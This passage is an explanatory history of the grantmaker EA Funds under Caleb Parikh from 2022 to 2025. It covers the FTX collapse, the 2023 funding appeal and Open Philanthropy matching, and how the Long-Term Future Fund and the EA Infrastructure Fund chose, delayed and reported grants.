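# EA Funds under Caleb Parikh, 2022 to 2025

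## EA Funds, its change of leader and the collapse of FTX

EA Funds is a charitable grantmaker that pools donations into four funds. Many of its grants go to individuals and very small projects. It came out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and time. Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who think protecting the long-term future is one of the most pressing moral tasks because far more people may live then than are alive now. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one of the four funds, was an early source of small grants for AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. Caleb Parikh led EA Funds from 2022, or slightly before, to 2025. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had become one of the movement's largest donors, went bankrupt.

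### How a donation became a grant

A donor to a pooled fund chooses a cause and lets the fund's managers choose the recipients. The Animal Welfare Fund paid mainly for work to help farmed animals. The Global Health and Development Fund supported technical help in spreading health programmes backed by good evidence. The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) supported effective altruism itself, through student groups, podcasts and national organisations. The LTFF covered global catastrophic risk, in practice mostly risk from AI. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, 2023) highlights LTFF grants including $23,544 for twelve episodes of a podcast on AI risk and $316,000 for SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors.

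Committees ran three of the funds, and staff of the charity evaluator GiveWell ran the global health fund, according to Jonas Vollmer and Sam Deere (2021) in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers*. Most committee members, also called fund managers, had full-time jobs in the field. Asya Bergal, who became chair of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in February 2021, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that its managers spent three to ten hours a week on the fund.

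Anyone could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) or the EA Infrastructure Fund, and from mid-2021 both took applications all year round. Parikh estimated that the form took less than an hour, though an anonymous reader replied that one applicant they knew had probably spent more than thirty hours on it. A fund manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and colleagues could add their own scores. The LTFF approved a grant if the average score cleared a threshold called the funding bar.

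EA Funds was housed within Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities, one British and one American, that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Because EA Funds was not a separate charity, donations to it legally went to EV. EV's operations staff paid out the grants and provided legal and technical support. Zhang and Parikh estimated that EA Funds cost about $700,000 a year to run, of which 60–80% had historically gone to EV for this work.

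Charity law could also affect who paid for a grant. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report on its December 2021 grants, the fund manager Oliver Habryka described a $60,000 award to Peter Hartree for six months of independent study and special projects. The committee liked the application but passed it to a private funder because charities can struggle to prove that "independent study" has a public benefit.

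### From Jonas Vollmer to Caleb Parikh

EA Funds started inside CEA in 2017 and separated from it in 2020, according to Parikh's August 2023 update for EA Funds. Only their management separated, and both stayed within the same legal charity. Vollmer was Executive Director in March 2021.

No public announcement of Vollmer's departure or Parikh's appointment seems to exist. The EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Funds* page has a dated list of posts going back to the launch, and none of the titles is about either event. Vollmer writes on his profile that he "previously" ran EA Funds, but gives no dates. He was still announcing changes to the application process in June 2021. By 3 April 2022 he was one of three people starting the Atlas Fellowship (2022), a scholarship and summer programme for teenagers. Parikh's list of forum posts includes an announcement on behalf of EA Funds from 23 May 2022,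 apparently as co-author. His earliest dated statement that he was in charge is a comment of 21 August 2022, in which he corrected a reader who thought EA Funds was part of CEA, writing that it was now "run by me". The handover had probably happened by the spring of 2022, but this is not certain, because Vollmer could have overlapped with his successor or started the fellowship while still in post.

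Parikh's title is also unclear. On the forum, where he posts as calebp, his profile says "I currently lead EA funds", and he does not call himself Executive Director there. In an undated reply to a grant applicant, he wrote "I run EA Funds" and added that Max Daniel chaired the EAIF. Each fund had a chair, and Parikh was responsible for the whole. Before leading EA Funds, he had worked for CEA as a contractor, on how well the community reasons, and as a research assistant at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. He also lists community building and global health policy.

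The job had also narrowed. Until late 2021 EA Funds both ran a donation website and made grants. A restructuring then gave the donation platform to Giving What We Can, an organisation best known for asking people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity. The new portal launched quietly in April 2022. In its May announcement, Giving What We Can said it would also take over the donor lottery and a site for cryptocurrency gifts, while EA Funds kept the four funds and refocused its homepage on applicants.

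Giving What We Can's representative gave several reasons in the comments. Its site had almost ten times the traffic of the EA Funds site and was already the largest source of new donors to the platform. Many users of the platform were surprised by some of the grants. Other grantmakers, including Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, were expanding in the same areas, so the funds mattered less as an outlet for unusual projects than they had in 2017. One regular donor objected that it was odd to send people to another organisation's website to support a fund. EA Funds was to publish its own reasoning later, but no 2022 post in the forum's list obviously does so.

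In hindsight, EA Funds gave up its donation platform at a bad time, about six months before it badly needed donors. Part of the case for doing so rested on a rival funder that was about to close. In August 2023 Parikh acknowledged that he had spent relatively little time looking after donors, preferring to bring in more good applications and improve the grantmaking.

### The money in 2022

In 2022 EA Funds paid out about $35M. Zhang and Parikh divide this into $12M from the LTFF, $13M from the EAIF, $6.4M from the Animal Welfare Fund and $4.8M from the Global Health and Development Fund. These figures add up to $36.2M, so the total is approximate. More than 300 of the grants were under $300,000, which they believed was more grants of that size than any other funder in effective altruism had made. In August 2023 Parikh was still the only full-time employee.

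Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, supplied 40% of the LTFF's funding in 2022 and 84% of the EAIF's. Donations that year came to $7.4M for the LTFF and $10M for the EAIF. If the percentages refer to those totals, Open Philanthropy gave roughly $3M to the LTFF and $8.4M to the EAIF. Over the year, the LTFF paid out about $4.6M more than it received, and the EAIF about $3M more. Ten months of that year had passed before FTX collapsed.

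Few people in the movement worried about money for most of 2022. *EA and the current funding situation*, an essay from that year, called for more projects that could absorb large sums. Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues reported in *September-December 2021* that the EAIF had approved 78.5% of its applications in those four months. The rate was just under 71% in the periods before and after. On 19 August 2022 Zhang, by then an LTFF fund manager, told a forum reader that the fund was "absolutely more restricted by having great grant applications than by money".

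### What the end of the FTX Future Fund changed

The FTX Future Fund was the longtermist giving programme of FTX, the exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried founded and ran. It opened in February 2022 and made grants quickly, partly by giving budgets to outside "regrantors" who could recommend grants on their own judgement. Both it and Open Philanthropy funded Vollmer's Atlas Fellowship. In November 2022 FTX could not meet its customers' withdrawals. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and the exchange filed for bankruptcy the next day. Projects that had counted on the fund had to look for money elsewhere, and the LTFF was an obvious place to try because it had an open application form and would consider almost anything.

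The LTFF raised its funding bar that month from 2.0 to 2.5. Bergal based the new figure on the funding gaps and remaining resources across all longtermist work, not only on the fund's own bank balance. In July 2023, when its own money ran short, the fund raised the bar again, to 2.9.

In the typical borderline application Zhang described, a student or recent graduate of a leading university, above average but not exceptional, asks for a stipend to do independent research that the fund managers do not find compelling. The median application of this kind would have just passed before November 2022 and just failed afterwards, when the bar was half a point higher on the ten-point scale. Zhang and Parikh estimated that, given the applications arriving in 2023, the old bar would have let through about $7.5M of grants in six months, and a bar of 2.5 about $5M.

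Rebecca Kagan, an LTFF fund manager who also sat on EV's board, left the fund because the aftermath of the FTX collapse took up her capacity. EV's two charities had never had chief executives; the heads of projects such as CEA reported directly to the boards. The British charity appointed an interim chief executive in November 2022, and the American one followed on 30 January 2023 (Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rebecca Kagan, 2023, *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF*). EV later reached a settlement with the FTX estate and began to wind down.

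The people involved suggest that the collapse also set off a surge of applications, but this is hard to establish. Bergal wrote that it brought more applications and made each decision harder, with more at stake. Zhang and Parikh described the quantity and quality of applications in 2023 as unusually high. These are first-hand reports, but none gives separate counts for the months before and after November 2022. The published figures cover overlapping periods, including the sixteen months in the payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues.

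| LTFF, period | Applications | Grants | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2020 | 211 | 34 | about $1.3M | Bergal |
| Calendar year 2022 | not given | not given | about $12M paid | Zhang and Parikh |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | about $9.1M | Bergal |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | not given | 327 | $12.16M paid | Bergal and colleagues |

(The second and fourth rows can hardly be measuring the same thing, or the fund would have paid out next to nothing in early 2023. Perhaps the calendar-year figure includes payments on grants approved in 2021.)

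Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) rose fourfold between 2020 and the year to March 2023, and grants nearly eightfold. But FTX collapsed about eight months into that last year, and the growth had started much earlier. Vollmer and Deere reported a record number of applications to EA Funds in November 2020 and a higher number in March 2021. The LTFF's *May 2021* (2021) report forecast spending of $3–8M for that year, against $1.4M in 2020. The LTFF then replaced its three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications, a change Bergal, Habryka and colleagues mentioned in passing in *July 2021*. Bergal pushed for the change, and in her *Reflections* she calls herself the person most responsible for the increase in applications.

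In August 2023 Zhang and Parikh estimated that each of the two funds received about 1,000 applications a year. That is about 14% more than the 878 in the year to March, but 1,000 is a round number, so the increase is uncertain. FTX was also not the only possible cause of any increase. Habryka noted that many of the strong applications waiting in the summer of 2023 came from SERI MATS participants who wanted to continue research they had begun on the programme.

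The fund's own application scores are the best evidence for a real change after the collapse. Zhang and Parikh wrote that the LTFF had never spent as much as $7.5M in any six months before November 2022 because too few applications cleared the old bar, but that by mid-2023 enough did. They were writing to raise money, and they conceded that the scores are imprecise for applications far from the threshold, but their claim fits Bergal's account. The collapse probably increased the number of applications, including good ones, but most of the fourfold growth was already under way and owed more to the fund's openness to applicants.

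Donations, however, fell. Zhang and Parikh blamed much of the fall on the FTX crash, which had left other longtermist organisations with funding gaps of their own to fill, and some of it on a bad year for technology shares and cryptocurrency, from which many donors had made their money. By summer 2023 the LTFF was receiving about $100,000 a month, and Open Philanthropy was about to replace its fixed grants with a temporary offer to match other donors' gifts two to one.

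## The 2023 funding shortfall and the separation from Open Philanthropy

In an EA Funds update on 2 August 2023, Parikh announced the matching offer and disclosed how close EA Funds had become to Open Philanthropy, its largest backer. Both fund chairs worked at Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal had joined it in April 2021, two months after becoming chair of the LTFF, and Max Daniel in November 2022, over a year after he took over the EAIF. Both reported to Claire Zabel, who also sat on the board of EV's British charity. As a board member, she had met Parikh regularly since he took the job and advised him on both daily problems and strategy.

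Open Philanthropy had also paid EA Funds' entire operating budget for the past year, on top of large fixed grants for the funds to distribute. Open Philanthropy reports that one of these grants gave the EAIF $4,929,000. Applicants seeking a second opinion after Open Philanthropy rejected them would be applying to a committee chaired by an Open Philanthropy employee.

Parikh offered some reassurance that most of the LTFF's money came from elsewhere, that the grants carried few restrictions, and that Open Philanthropy as an organisation saw little of what the funds did. The EAIF, however, had received most of its 2022 money from Open Philanthropy. Parikh also reported that some fund managers wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight in grant decisions than either he or the Open Philanthropy grantmaker assessing EA Funds thought necessary. This meant that Open Philanthropy's views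 could influence decisions without anyone giving instructions.

### The terms of the separation

Open Philanthropy's staff proposed the separation earlier in 2023 and worked out the steps with Parikh. Daniel stepped down on the day of the update, and Bergal planned to do the same in October. Parikh would meet a different EV board member. Instead of making a fixed grant, Open Philanthropy would give $2 for every $1 that others donated to the LTFF or the EAIF for six months, up to $3.5M per fund.

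After the FTX Future Fund closed, EA Funds and Open Philanthropy both wanted a visibly independent grantmaker. Small projects depended heavily on one funder, and people were reluctant to disagree with it in public. EA Funds wanted to be free to support work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising. Each organisation also wanted some protection from the other's mistakes, and Zhang and Parikh later wrote that Open Philanthropy was partly concerned about its reputation.

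It is less clear that the separation would change the grants much. In the comments on EA Funds' update, a reader asked how the funds would bring in more diverse perspectives, the first benefit on Parikh's list. Parikh replied that there were no explicit plans, then withdrew the remark when the reader pointed out that it didn't match the list. Zhang expected the funds to share somewhat fewer errors with Open Philanthropy, but didn't expect their worldview to change substantively. The new rule covered only chairs, so Open Philanthropy employees could still serve as ordinary fund managers.

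In a section of EA Funds' update, Zabel wrote that the match was meant to amplify the judgement of outsiders who had looked at the funds and liked them, and "should not necessarily be interpreted as a strong endorsement". It was still based on good past experience, as the funds seemed to have reasonable processes and had often supported valuable projects that Open Philanthropy had not come across. Open Philanthropy would not match gifts from anyone who gave the two funds more than $5M a year combined, or who seemed to give the wider field more than $20M, because Zabel did not want the funds to replace one dominant donor with another.

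The match also required the funds to keep operating broadly as they had before. They could do other things, but Open Philanthropy would not automatically match donations for that work. This was in some tension with the aim of independence, since a fund that used its new freedom straight away could lose matching money.

The value of the match to a donor also depended on what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Zabel said it would probably go to other longtermist grants, so a donation redirected the money to the LTFF. Zhang made the same point on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, and warned that the altruistic value could be much less than three times the gift. If an Open Philanthropy dollar does *v* times as much good as an LTFF dollar, a matched $1 gift does as much good as 1 + 2(1 − *v*) unmatched dollars to the LTFF. The match therefore adds nothing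 for a donor who thinks the two equally good, while in Zhang's examples the multiplier is 1.2 for a donor who puts *v* at 0.9 and 2.8 for one who puts it at 0.1.

### The arithmetic of the appeal

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was close to running out of money. It had $992,870 in reserve on 3 July 2023, according to the fund's *April 2023* (2023), and had been spending about $1M a month that spring. It hoped to raise at least $10M for the coming year.

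On 29 August Zhang and Parikh published a fuller appeal. They wanted the LTFF to make $1M of grants a month for six months and to pay $200,000 towards EA Funds' running costs, a total of $6.2M. Parikh expected about $0.7M in donations if nothing changed. Open Philanthropy would add $1.4M to that, leaving a shortfall of $4.1M.

A further $2M from donors would close the gap. Open Philanthropy would have $2.1M left under its $3.5M matching limit. The first $1.05M of new donations would use up that $2.1M, bringing in $3.15M in total, and the remaining $0.95M would be unmatched.

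The EAIF's target was $5M. Matching would raise its expected donations from $0.4M to $1.2M. Another $1.3M from donors, with $2.5M of matching, would cover the remaining $3.8M.

The update four weeks earlier had given smaller shortfalls for both funds:

| Six months, $M | LTFF, 2 August | LTFF, 29 August | EAIF, 2 August | EAIF, 29 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Running costs | none | 0.2 | none | 0.2 |
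| Expected donations with match | 2.16 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Shortfall | 3.84 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Further donations needed | 1.27 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Nearly all of the difference between the shortfalls comes from running costs, and the rest from rounding. The amount the LTFF needed from donors rose from $1.27M to $2M because the first calculation assumed that Open Philanthropy would match every new dollar. Matching those dollars and the $0.72M already expected would have required about $4M from Open Philanthropy, half a million more than it had offered.

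The LTFF's target matched its recent spending, but the EAIF's had a weaker basis. To set it, Zhang and Parikh estimated how much of the fund's past spending would meet Open Philanthropy's own bar for community building, after what they called fairly brief input from Open Philanthropy. This was an odd standard for a fund that was trying to become independent of Open Philanthropy.

Two LTFF fund managers vouched for the pending applications. Oliver Habryka thought the next $1.3M (about $430,000 before matching) would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker, though he had reservations about the fund and was unsure about the value of donations beyond roughly $2M. Lawrence Chan wanted to fund a third to a half of the AI safety projects he had looked at.

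### What the funds raised and spent

By 13 September, two weeks after the appeal, the LTFF had about $1.1M in donations and firm promises, and the EAIF had about $0.5M. Both amounts already exceeded Parikh's forecasts for the whole six months. Matching funds brought the totals to about $3.3M and $1.5M. Zhang wrote that the funds were no longer "very funding constrained", although the LTFF could spend only about $550,000 a month and the EAIF about $250,000, well below their targets.

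On 21 December Zhang reported that donors had filled the LTFF's match. The EAIF had drawn only $1.3M of its $3.5M, and he did not expect it to reach the limit by the deadline at the end of January, which it did not. The EAIF's payout report, *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* (2024), lists about $1.2M in donations from individuals since the end of August 2023. Open Philanthropy matched about $1M of that, which brought the total to $3.2M and left around $1.5M of the offer unused.

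In December 2023, Open Philanthropy made grants to EA Funds totaling $5,026,513, for regranting through the two funds and for operating expenses. Most of this was probably matching money, since donors had unlocked $4.8M in matching by 21 December.

Missing the rest of the match seems to have done the EAIF little harm. Between mid-June 2023 and the end of March 2024 it granted $1.39M, or about $146,000 a month, compared with the $800,000 a month in the appeal. It had about $2.3M in reserve when it published the report. During these months the fund had no permanent chair and was shifting its strategy towards research and community building that did not favour a particular cause. Donors who gave to the EAIF in September because it was short of money could reasonably have felt misled, even if the forecast was sincere.

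The LTFF's need looks more real. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund approved $6.29M of grants over those eleven months, about $570,000 a month. Its funding bar peaked around September 2023, then returned to roughly its early-2023 level as the donations arrived.

Replacing the chairs was harder than raising the money. Parikh had warned in August that it would be difficult, and one reader had asked why the chairs were leaving before their successors were in place. The LTFF advertised for a full-time chair and later stopped accepting applications. By the time the two payout reports came out, Open Philanthropy's staff had given up the chairs, and Parikh was interim chair of both funds as well as head of EA Funds. Zhang had joined him as EA Funds' second full-time employee.

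### Whether the match was an exit grant

Parikh argued in the comments on the appeal that the match was a good sign. Open Philanthropy had given the funds large grants before and was now paying to encourage other donors, which suggested to him that it rated the funds above its other options. Another commenter, Michael St Jules, thought it quite plausible that EA Funds no longer met Open Philanthropy's bar for longtermist work, which had recently risen so far that about half its earlier grants in the area would have failed. He said the match might be one last large exit grant, like the one Open Philanthropy made when it spun off its criminal justice work. He added that Bergal and Daniel would now have more time for Open Philanthropy's own grantmaking.

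St Jules's reading has considerable support. Open Philanthropy started the conversation and made no commitment beyond six months, and Zabel wrote that it was partly trying to conserve its support "for the projects that seem best to us". But she never wrote that the funds had fallen below the new bar, and the December grants show that Open Philanthropy was still contributing to operating costs. The match looks like the end of its routine grants for the two funds to give away, but it is unclear whether this reflected a lower opinion of them.

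### How urgent the donations were

Another commenter, Aaron Bergman, asked what "right now" in the appeal's title meant. Parikh guessed that $100 in August was worth as much to the funds as $140 three months later, or about $350 six months later, after the match ended. He described the numbers as mostly a gut impression.

Tyler Maule found this implausible. It implied simple interest of 160% a year, or 284% if compounded quarterly, and at that rate he expected donors to give earlier or borrow. He doubted that a recipient would prefer $10,000 today to $14,000 in three months. Many of the borderline grants were stipends for six to twelve months, so the fund could pay half now and the rest when the larger donors arrived.

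Parikh replied that the funds had unusually good applications and unusually little money, and that he expected more donations in December. Daniel Eth, a guest fund manager, said that extra money would mostly pay for more grants, not larger ones, so the comparison with a single recipient was wrong. The claim was that the next project the fund could afford in August was about 40% better per dollar than the next one it could afford in November. Zhang said that if they had waited for the usual end-of-year appeal, he would have preferred $10,000 in August to $20,000 in December. But publishing the appeal changed the calculation, because other donors might now fill the gap, and he admitted that this confused him.

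Parikh's six-month figure is less extreme than it looks. A matched $100 gave the fund $300, so asking for $350 without a match adds a premium of only about 17%. The LTFF's later experience supports the direction of his guess, because its funding bar fell and later dollars paid for weaker projects. It does not support a particular rate, and the worst of the shortage had passed within weeks.

### Objections to the funds themselves

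Some potential donors had objections unrelated to timing. In a comment on EA Funds' update, a long-time donor described the EAIF and the LTFF as a "slush fund" that let Open Philanthropy and EV hand out money to their friends. The donor later conceded that this might be out of date, or unfair to the LTFF, but still objected that effective altruists working on pandemics seemed to look for expertise among people who shared their values rather than among the leading specialists. The donor also maintained that paying students to run university groups was wasteful and made the movement look self-serving, since most college clubs manage with volunteers.

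Staff asked for examples of pandemic grants that the LTFF should have refused, or good ones it had turned down. The donor did not want to dispute specific grants in the comments and offered to talk privately instead. On student groups, staff replied that organisers were mostly too young and too little known to be anyone's friends. They added that groups with paid organisers seemed to achieve more, but acknowledged that stronger groups might be more likely to get paid organisers. The EAIF had already stopped funding university groups.

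The donor named no pandemic grant in public and admitted to having no clear idea how common the problem was, so the charge of favouritism remained unproven. But the field was small. When Zhang raised money on Manifund, he had to disclose that the LTFF had funded Manifund's parent organisation, and he asked anyone who had received LTFF money in the past year not to direct Manifund's money to the fund. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who did commit money there, disclosed that he was a former LTFF fund manager.

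Sapphire, a user of the forum LessWrong, would have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day but suspected that AI safety funding in practice helped to advance AI capabilities, and pointed to links between people in the appeal and the AI company Anthropic. Several LTFF fund managers replied, but according to a later summary by Zhang and colleagues, the managers could not offer strong assurances that their work was not harmful overall.

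### The AI Risk Mitigation Fund

In the August appeal, EA Funds also said it wanted to set up a separate programme to reach new donors who worried about catastrophic risks from AI but had no interest in effective altruism or longtermism. One commenter liked the idea because longtermism had been getting bad press. Eth's reasons were instead that people who had never heard of longtermism were starting to care about AI safety, and that some effective altruists wanted to support AI work without also paying for biosecurity. A past LTFF donor who gave less than $10,000 a year said they would be very interested in such a fund, in a comment on the copy of the appeal that Linch Zhang (2023) posted on LessWrong.

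The plan became the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM Fund, a spin-off from the LTFF. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (2023) announced a "soft launch" on 27 December, before it was fully ready, so that American donors could give within the tax year. The fund would pay for technical safety research, policy work and the training of new researchers. It said supporters could tell friends about it but asked them not to post public links yet. Its team counted the LTFF's early grants to Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI risk, as part of its own record.

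At first the two funds had roughly the same staff. The ARM Fund sought out more projects itself, particularly in information security, while the LTFF mostly waited for applications. The ARM Fund's advisory board included people from Open Philanthropy, so the separation did not extend to advice. The ARM Fund also outlasted its parent, the LTFF. Parikh wrote in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that some LTFF fund managers planned to keep making grants through the ARM Fund.

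### Appeals in 2024 and 2025

The LTFF was asking for money again by late 2024. Linch Zhang (2024) argued in *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* that it needed "well over $1M annually", since $1M pays for about ten person-years of work. This was a minimum, but it was still far below the $1M a month in the 2023 appeal.

Independence was now a large part of the LTFF's case to donors. Zhang wrote that AI companies paid for much of the technical safety work and that researchers hoping for jobs there might hesitate to criticise them. The LTFF could also take over areas that Open Philanthropy had left for reasons other than their expected impact. Asked for examples, Habryka guessed that its main donor's concerns about public relations would now lead Open Philanthropy to avoid several kinds of project, including research on digital sentience, campaigns to pause AI development and a right-leaning AI think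 tank. Neel Nanda, who called the LTFF his default place to donate, wondered whether it should leave early-career grants to Open Philanthropy and concentrate on work Open Philanthropy would not fund.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* appealed to donors with fictionalised versions of applications that had narrowly passed or failed. In December, Zhang, Parikh and Habryka (2024) wrote in *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* that there were many more promising projects than a year earlier, but less money available for many of them, and less flexible money. They planned to use the round to reset the funding bar.

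That winter, by contrast, the EA Infrastructure Fund's *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* (2024) told donors that the fund had enough money, even though its bar was higher than in earlier years. One reader found this strange when groups such as EA Poland were short of funds. Jamie Harris, a fund manager, invited applications for more than $500,000 in *Ideas EAIF is excited to receive applications for*. By the spring, the fund's *EAIF is now more funding constrained* (2025) was asking for donations again.

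In November 2025, Harri Besceli reported in *Marginal Funding at EAIF* (2025) that the fund had made 34 grants worth $2.4M so far that year and expected to reach $2.8M by year's end. It would then have about $0.9M left, so it needed another $1.9M to grant as much in 2026. The EAIF and the Animal Welfare Fund, but not the LTFF, appeared in *Meet the Candidates* (2025), the list for the EA Forum's annual vote on where to send a pot of donations.

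## How grants were chosen, delayed and reported

### From application to payment

Anyone deciding whether to answer these appeals had to judge how well the funds chose their grants. At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), this depended first on the principal investigator, the fund manager who investigated and scored an application. According to its payout report, the fund approved 50.0% of the applications it evaluated between January 2022 and April 2023, but 37.4% of all it received, so it must have rejected about a quarter in an initial screening, before they reached a principal investigator.

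In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), managers answering readers' questions said that two or three people usually evaluated each grant, with more for grants that were large, risky or close to the funding bar. The second evaluator was often just the chair. Bergal wrote that most applications were investigated by only one fund manager, whose findings she then checked.

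The managers voted on a $99,330 application from Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for people new to AI safety. Its principal investigator strongly supported it, but two colleagues who examined it in detail doubted that it met the bar. Some managers worried that newcomers who discovered the field through these sites might come away unimpressed. The grant passed. Zhang and colleagues explain that the fund leaned towards approving grants when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because they thought strong individual enthusiasm identified the few grants with very large effects better than mild general approval did. Averaging the scores can have the same result. A 5 and two 2s average 3.0, which is above the mid-2023 bar of 2.9, while three scores of 2.5 average below it.

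For personal stipends, managers often started from 70% of what the applicant could earn for similar work in industry. If a request was far from that figure, they considered changing it, more often down than up, and the chair and Parikh reviewed the amount. Habryka, who used the same rule, wanted stipends high enough to keep talented people from going into industry and low enough to put off anyone who saw an LTFF grant as easy money with little supervision. After FTX collapsed, he wondered whether the fund should pay much less and accept losing some of those people.

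EV then did legal checks and paid the grant. When CEA was the host charity, it checked whether each grant fitted its charitable objectives and was logistically feasible, according to the Long-Term Future Fund (2019), and EV's checks were probably similar. EV also preferred not to make grants below about $2,000 because of the administrative cost, and one fund manager believed EV might not be legally allowed to fund campaigns for legislation. EV's lawyers asked the fund to publish eligibility criteria, which covered people who were starting out, were considering a career change or had "several years of experience". A reader of the April 2023 report from the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) objected that this sounded like everyone. The reply was that parts of the text were a compromise between the fund and other people at EV.

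### What more money would buy

During the 2023 appeal, the Long-Term Future Fund published *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* to show donors which projects depended on their money. Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. He and Zhang then drew applications at random from each band of the ranking, and Zhang altered and combined them into fictional examples.

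With $1M to spend over six months, the fund might give $120,000 to a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning for a year's work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. It might also give a physics PhD student $7,500 for four months to move into AI safety. With $5M, it could add $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations, and $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts into Spanish. The fund's bar at the time was between these two levels. With $10M, the bar would be lower than the fund had ever set it, and the fund might give a student $2,000 to present an alignment paper at a prestigious conference even though the managers did not think the research especially valuable.

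Most of these projects would be hard to sort into the right tier from their descriptions alone. Zhang and Parikh acknowledged that they had said little about the applicants, whose ability and fit with the project strongly affected real decisions. Zhang also counted rumours of bad conduct against an applicant, even when they were too slight for the movement's community health team to investigate. Donors could therefore learn roughly what kind of work an extra dollar would fund, but couldn't check whether the managers had picked the right people to do it.

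The quality of the marginal grant also depended on how much money the fund received, because it did not normally save donations from one year to the next. After a windfall it would look for more applications and lower the bar. Zhang and Parikh argued against saving on the grounds that donors were better placed to decide when to give, that the fund could not invest its reserves aggressively, and that people had complained in the past about unspent money. The bar the fund adopted at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year, if the scores were consistent over time.

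### How long applicants waited

The LTFF's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. Bergal put the mean across the fund's whole history at 54 days, though she called this figure very unstable. In September 2023, Zhang gave similar numbers, a median of about a month and a mean of two months, and called them "obviously very bad". The fund had told applicants it would answer within eight weeks, and typically in four. The median was close to four weeks, but the much higher mean implies that some applicants waited far longer than eight weeks.

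A commenter named Ryan considered these failings severe. Applicants whose deadline had passed might have to send several emails and wait weeks more to find out what was happening, and Ryan suggested that donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should perhaps look elsewhere. Zhang called this "very fair" and admitted that he often felt he did not have the basics under control. Parikh disagreed. He had heard similar complaints about the other main funders in effective altruism, and the LTFF had evaluated more than 1,000 applications in sixteen months with mostly part-time staff. Someone with long experience of nonprofit fundraising guessed that 80% of institutional funders kept applicants waiting longer than two months.

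That comparison is a reasonable defence of the fund's speed, but Ryan also complained about inaccurate deadlines and unanswered emails. Parikh agreed that the fund's deadlines should be more accurate. EA Funds staff later said they had reworded the forms in August and September 2023 to give aims instead of commitments.

The EAIF had the same trouble. In *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund*, an applicant described having to ask for updates so often that it felt like spamming. One commenter knew of two other applications from 2023 that had succeeded after severe delays and poor communication. Another had waited four months for the LTFF, which was also unresponsive to email. These few cases come from people with a reason to speak up, so they show that long silences happened but not how often.

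The EA Infrastructure Fund's *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024* (2024) gives a median response time of 27 days for June 2023 to March 2024 and a median turnaround of 57 days for grants it had paid, which suggests that paperwork and payment took about another month after approval. In a reply to the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, which had criticised EA Funds, an EA Funds staff member described evaluation as slower than they would like, though broadly faster than at comparable funds.

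### Why the fund was slow

In the reflections she published as departing chair, Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame and argued that the fund's structure did not suit its workload. Applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The people evaluating them had other jobs and no manager at the fund, so it was hard to count on anyone, including her, to work regular hours or keep track of deadlines. When the fund ran three rounds a year, evaluators could plan for a few busy weeks, but rolling applications gave each applicant a separate deadline and required steady work all year.

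Fund managers also left often, and Bergal spent more time on an application when the person investigating it was new. She had to assign the work, chase deadlines and check decisions, which made her a bottleneck. Managers had little time left to discuss grants with each other. Bergal described this as a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Zhang attributed some of the dysfunction to Bergal's uncertainty about whether the LTFF was a better use of her time than her job at Open Philanthropy.

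More managers would have helped, but the fund struggled to hire them, especially in technical AI alignment, because experts generally wanted to concentrate on their own work. Bergal was not convinced that people doing good research should take on grantmaking as well, and thought her doubts had made her a less persuasive recruiter. Hiring people she considered weaker had not solved the problem, because she could not quickly tell how far to trust their summaries and felt she had to read the full applications herself.

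Joel Becker, a commenter, wondered why other funders found part-time grantmakers so easily. He had heard that the FTX Future Fund had 100 to 200 regrantors and recommenders, and Manifund had sixteen. Bergal replied that regrantors back the projects they like in their own time, while LTFF managers were supposed to spend at least five hours a week on whatever applications arrived. Adam Gleave, a former LTFF manager, was by then a regrantor at Manifund.

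Kagan, the fund manager who had left after FTX collapsed, concluded instead, in a comment on Bergal's post, that the fund should hire people with more time and less expertise. Busy managers with little support relied on their personal networks, she wrote, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money, and promising people outside effective altruism were easy to miss. Her first-hand account gives some support to the charge of favouritism a donor made that same week, although she blamed lack of time rather than a wish to reward friends. Parikh was also interested in junior positions, but he and Bergal both thought less experienced evaluators would miss serious downsides. Neither side had data on how much hiring them would speed up grants or worsen them.

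The funding shortage added to the delays. In the summer of 2023, the fund put roughly the weakest 40% of grants above its bar on hold until it knew how much it could raise. Managers also spent time referring applicants to other funders.

### What the funds reported

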